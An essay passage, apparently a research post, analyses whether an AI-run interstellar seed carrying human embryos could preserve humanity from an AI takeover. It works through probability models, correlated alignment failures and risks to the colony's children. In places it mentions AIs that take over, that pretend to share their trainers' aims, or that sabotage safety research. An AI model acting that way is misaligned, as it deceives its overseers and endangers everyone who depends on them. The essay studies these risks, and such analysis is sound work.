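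An AI that wanted the resources around the colonists' star would also come eventually. Suppose the seed leaves just before the takeover at a tenth of light speed, and the AI ignores it for a century before spreading outward at half light speed. The AI would reach Proxima Centauri 66 years after the seed, which might give the first children time to grow up and have grandchildren.

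## If a trustworthy AI could run the seed, why flee at all?

Suppose the makers could launch in time and had an AI that they trusted with the ship and the children. They would then have to explain why they weren't using it to protect Earth. The dilemma runs as follows:

1. Either people can build an AI that is able to run a seed and safe to trust with one, or they cannot.
2. If they can, they could use it to make Earth safe, and nobody would need to flee.
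3. If they cannot, the seed would be unsafe.
4. So a seed is either unnecessary or unsafe.

Premises 2 and 3 can both be challenged. Running a nursery and some factories may be much easier than protecting a planet, so an AI could be capable enough to run the seed but not to protect Earth. Trust also comes in degrees. People might think an AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and those odds are too low to stake Earth on but might be enough for a last resort.

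### An AI weaker than the one people fear

A seed needs an AI with roughly the abilities of a good engineering team and a good parent, while the AI people would be fleeing can defeat everyone on Earth. Between those two levels of ability, people may be able to build an AI they have good reason to trust, even though they could not yet trust a superintelligence.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a similar range, a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to handle AI but cannot take over, given the precautions in place. He suggests that developers might slow down there and use the AI to do alignment research, secure software, detect rogue AIs and support agreements between rivals. The AI agents that reduced ten known faults in other models are an early example of this. So if this range exists, an AI that could run a seed would also be very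 useful on Earth.

Carlsmith's range also depends on precautions that a seed would lack, so an AI that is safe on Earth could be dangerous to the colony.

This reply still has some force, because an AI that could run a seed might be unable to solve alignment in the time left. Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety research is good, whereas they can easily tell whether a furnace works. He also worries that an AI seeking power might sabotage safety research while doing other work well. Such an AI might run a seed's factory very well, because it alone would control the factory.

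The range may also be too short to use. Carlsmith doubts that people will necessarily get a sweet spot, or keep it for long. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) doubts that there will be a clear gap in time between AI that can do expert AI research by itself and fully general AI. If the range lasted a year, alignment researchers could use the AI's results as they arrived, but the makers of a seed would have only an unfinished starship, and nobody could escape in it.

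### Trusting one's own AI but not a rival's

People might have an AI they could trust and still fear somebody else's. Suppose ten organisations each build a powerful AI, and each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and taking over. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A seed that carried one of these AIs would have only a 5 per cent chance of carrying a misaligned one.

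Premise 2 assumes that a trustworthy AI could protect Earth from other AIs. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that it would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AI enough to let it act. Byrnes suspects that only extreme measures would work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building out-of-control AGIs.

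*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that attackers often have the advantage because they need only one of the many weak points a defender has to protect. If a defender secured each of 100 independent weak points with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them would hold would be about 37 per cent. AI could reduce the attacker's advantage in some fields. Carlsmith points out, for example, that if AI could prove enough of the world's software secure, rogue AIs would find it much harder to break into computers.

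Fear of a rival's AI is a good reason to want a seed, but those who fear it may be unable to build one. Launching a heavy seed would take years of the world's present energy supply. Anyone with that much industry would have a lot of influence over rivals, so a group too weak to restrain its rivals would probably be too weak to launch. Each of the ten organisations might also believe that its own AI was the safe one.

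### Would the two AIs fail together?

A seed could be worth building as a second attempt at a safe AI, in case the first fails on Earth. The second attempt would help less if it tended to fail in the same circumstances as the first.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give a simple model of this. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
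- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of failure at each layer, it is about 66 per cent.

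A seed would be a fifth layer. People would need it only if the other four had failed, so its chance of success in that case is the one that matters. That chance could be lower than its overall chance, because if alignment has failed on Earth, it may well have failed on the seed too. If the seed had an even chance of success after the other layers had failed, it would halve the 6.25 per cent to about 3.1 per cent, but with a 10 per cent chance it would reduce the figure only to about 5.6 per cent.

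Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why AIs trained by similar methods may fail together. They compare seven alignment techniques by seven conditions under which each might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to the way companies already train AI:

- People rate the AI's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer.
- Another AI does the rating, following written principles.
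- A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI.

Dung and Mai find that these three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each might fail if the AI learned early to pretend to share its trainers' aims, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Combining them would therefore add little protection, for the same reason that extra planets add little in Ord's example. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on reasoning about the techniques rather than on experiments.

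Experiments also provide some evidence that different models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The makers of a seed could have this problem if they used one AI to check another.

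*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models may have been built with similar architectures and trained on much of the same text, with similar feedback. These correlations are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice result, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Both studies measured mistakes about facts, and mistakes in different AIs' aims could be more or less alike.

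The makers could try to make failures more independent by training the onboard AI in an unusual way. Dung and Mai find the fewest weaknesses in two techniques. "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It would be hard to use on a seed, which needs an AI that acts for decades without instructions. The other technique, iterated amplification, has a person break a difficult task into pieces for weaker AIs and then trains a new AI on the combined result. No leading model is trained this way, partly because it requires so much human work. A launch window of a few years leaves little time to develop either technique.

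### When does a second attempt do more good than harm?

The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, not estimates. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover on Earth, q the chance that the onboard AI is misaligned, and s the chance that the seed works physically. Let j be the chance that an AI takes over Earth and the onboard AI is also misaligned.

The seed rescues humanity if Earth falls, the onboard AI is aligned and the seed works. The chance of this is s(p − j). But the seed releases a new misaligned AI from a safe Earth if Earth does not fall, the onboard AI is misaligned and the seed works. The chance of this is s(q − j). The difference is

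s(p − j) − s(q − j) = s(p − q)

The joint failure chance j cancels out. If the two outcomes count equally, the seed does more good than harm whenever its AI is less likely to be misaligned than Earth is to fall, however closely the two failures are correlated.

Let p be 0.2 and q be 0.1. If the failures are independent, j is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. If they are strongly correlated, j might be 0.08. The table shows both cases before multiplying each figure by s.

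| | j = 0.02 | j = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rescue | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Chance of releasing a misaligned AI from a safe Earth | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Difference, if the two count equally | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference, if the release counts three times as much | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Difference, if the release counts half as much | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Rescue is less likely if the AIs on Earth and on the ship tend to fail together. If Earth has fallen, the chance that the onboard AI is also misaligned is 10 per cent when failures are independent and 40 per cent when they are correlated. But correlation reduces the chance of releasing a misaligned AI from a safe Earth by as much as it reduces the chance of rescue, because a misaligned onboard AI is then more likely to have left an Earth that was already lost.

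A release and a rescue probably don't matter equally. If a release counts w times as much as a rescue, the balance becomes s[(p − j) − w(q − j)]. A release could count for more because it might endanger billions of people on a safe Earth, while a rescue would save a small colony. Even if 100 colonists multiplied at 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest rate at which Earth's population has ever grown, they would take about 900 years to reach eight billion. Cappelen and colleagues don't count an escape as survival if it leaves humanity drastically smaller for thousands of years. But people on a safe Earth might be able to stop the misaligned AI, so a release could count for less.

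The calculation also assumes that a double failure does no extra harm, since Earth is already lost. But the children on the seed would still have a misaligned AI as their guardian. If this were as bad as a rescue is good, the balance with equal weights would fall from 0.10 to 0.08 if the failures were independent and to 0.02 if they were correlated.

Using the same s for both outcomes also favours the seed. A misaligned AI could establish itself without a working artificial womb or a habitat, while a rescue needs both and must also escape any pursuer. Suppose a rescue had a 5 per cent chance of working and the machines alone had a 20 per cent chance of establishing themselves. If the failures are independent, the chance of rescue would be 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9 per cent, and the chance of a release would be 0.2 × 0.08, or 1.6 per cent. The seed would then do more harm than good even though p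 is twice q.

### Is a poor chance better than none?

If Earth were certain to fall (p = 1), launching a seed could not endanger an Earth that would otherwise be safe. The chance of rescue would be s(1 − q), which is positive even for a very unreliable AI. People in this position could reasonably launch a seed that nobody else should launch, if they thought the risk to the children acceptable.

However, the makers must launch before the takeover, when they are unlikely to be sure it is coming. If they wait until they are sure, the AI may already be able to stop them. Taking a poor chance of escape makes sense only if they would otherwise have no chance, and they could rarely know that in time.

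Even people who are sure that Earth will fall have an alternative to fleeing. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if every survival story fails, people should try to delay the disaster. A one-year delay would give the people now alive about eight billion more years of life in total. A colony that stayed at 1,000 people would need about eight million years to match that. The colony could grow, and its descendants might eventually outnumber everyone on Earth, so this comparison favours delay only for those who care more about people already alive.

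### What a failed seed could do

Many failed seeds would hurt nobody. If the engine broke or the embryos died in storage, the makers would lose only their investment. A seed would do serious harm if its machines survived with the wrong aims or its children survived in terrible conditions.

JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a hostile superintelligence at any one star could threaten every other settled system, perhaps with self-replicating probes, because attack will eventually be stronger than defence. If each of ten million settled systems had an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting such a disaster, at least one would almost certainly do so. JordanStone would therefore ban interstellar travel until people know how to govern many star systems. But a reader who replied to the piece thinks civilisations could defend themselves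 against self-replicating probes.

The argument from accumulated risk is much stronger for a galaxy full of independent settlements than for a single seed. One seed would raise the same concern only if it began spreading to other stars. A built-in limit on growth would help prevent this, as long as the onboard AI could not remove it.

People on a safe Earth might also catch the seed. JordanStone points out that later, faster ships could overtake an early mission. The slow voyage makes it hard to escape a hostile AI, but it would also give people time to discover a fault in the seed's AI decades after launch and still arrive first. They would need to know the destination, though, and makers who hid it from a hostile AI would also hide it from anyone who wanted to help the children or stop the machines.

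The onboard AI could harm the children even if it had the right aims. It might be bad at raising them, or it might keep them alive in a failing habitat because its makers had told it to preserve humanity no matter what. The children would not have chosen to take part, and nobody could remove them from the AI's care.

JordanStone thinks that locking a civilisation into vast, inescapable suffering would be worse than its extinction. A few dozen unhappy children would be far from that, but a colony under a cruel or indifferent AI could grow for centuries. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* answers a related argument by Phil Torres, who expects space settlement to lead to endless conflict and suffering. It objects that Torres counts the miserable lives that settlement might create but leaves out the good ones. That is a fair objection to an argument against all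 settlement, but it gives less support to an untested seed, because nobody yet knows whether lives there are more likely to be good or miserable.

The makers could reduce the risk by having the machines run a habitat for years before thawing any embryos. A seed that never thawed its embryos would harm no children. But the onboard AI would have to decide whether the habitat was good enough, so this precaution would protect the children only if the AI was honest and cared about them.

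### What else could the effort achieve?

A seed would use money, talent and political attention that could go towards making Earth safer. Nick D and Rob S debated a related choice in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019). They agreed that humanity should build sealed, self-sufficient "lifeboats", but disagreed about whether to put them in space or on Earth.

The advocate of space argued that distance would protect a colony from asteroid strikes, pandemics and nuclear war on Earth. But a colony would cost much more than a refuge on Earth. Scaling down an estimate by Elon Musk gives $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transporting 16,000 people and their equipment to Mars, before any construction. The advocate of Earth proposed a building for the same number of people at about $1 billion, plus the cost of equipment for food and energy.

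People in a shelter on Earth would also be easier to rescue. In Biosphere 2, an experiment in Arizona, eight people lived in a sealed habitat from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months, the oxygen fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent of the air, until some of them had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple sums. Staff outside pumped in more oxygen, but on Mars or at another star, the same fault might have killed everyone.

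The advocate of space agreed that people should build shelters on Earth first. The advocate of Earth then conceded the whole debate, because a government that lost interest could easily close a shelter on Earth but would find it too expensive to bring thousands of colonists home. A seed would be even harder to abandon, but for the same reason nobody could correct it.

Nick D and Rob S concluded that shelters on Earth could survive anything that a space colony could, except a rogue AI or "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything. Cheap shelters are therefore a poor substitute for an escape seed. But a colony in the solar system might not be much better. One participant in Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate* thought it would be almost useless against AI, but accepted that it could help against other dangers, including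 unforeseen ones.

The other dangers give little reason to hurry. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid strike causing human extinction is one in 100 million a year. At that rate, spending a century on alignment before settling other stars would add about a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid.

One reader of the 2019 debate asked whether the money would do more good if it made a catastrophe slightly less likely. Another replied that prevention does more good but that a backup protects against almost every danger at once. As a rough comparison for AI using the illustrative numbers, if s were 5 per cent and the two outcomes counted equally, the seed's net benefit would be 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.1), or half a percentage point. The same effort would do more good on Earth if it could reduce the chance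 of a takeover by more than that. Even a smaller reduction would be enough, because preventing a takeover would save everyone alive as well as humanity's future.

Building the seed and aligning AI would compete mainly for alignment researchers, computing power and the few years before a possible takeover. But engineers who build engines and radiation shields could not easily switch to alignment research, and better alignment would make both Earth and the seed safer. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that investment in space industry could reduce future competition between humans and AIs for resources.

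A seed programme could also make a takeover more likely. Its makers would want very capable AI as soon as possible and might press developers to move faster. Carlsmith worries that the hope of using AI to make AI safe could make people complacent, or give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems. The hope of escape could have the same effects. Political leaders might take slightly greater risks if they thought a seed would preserve humanity. In the example above, an increase of half a percentage point in the chance of a takeover would cancel the seed's whole benefit.
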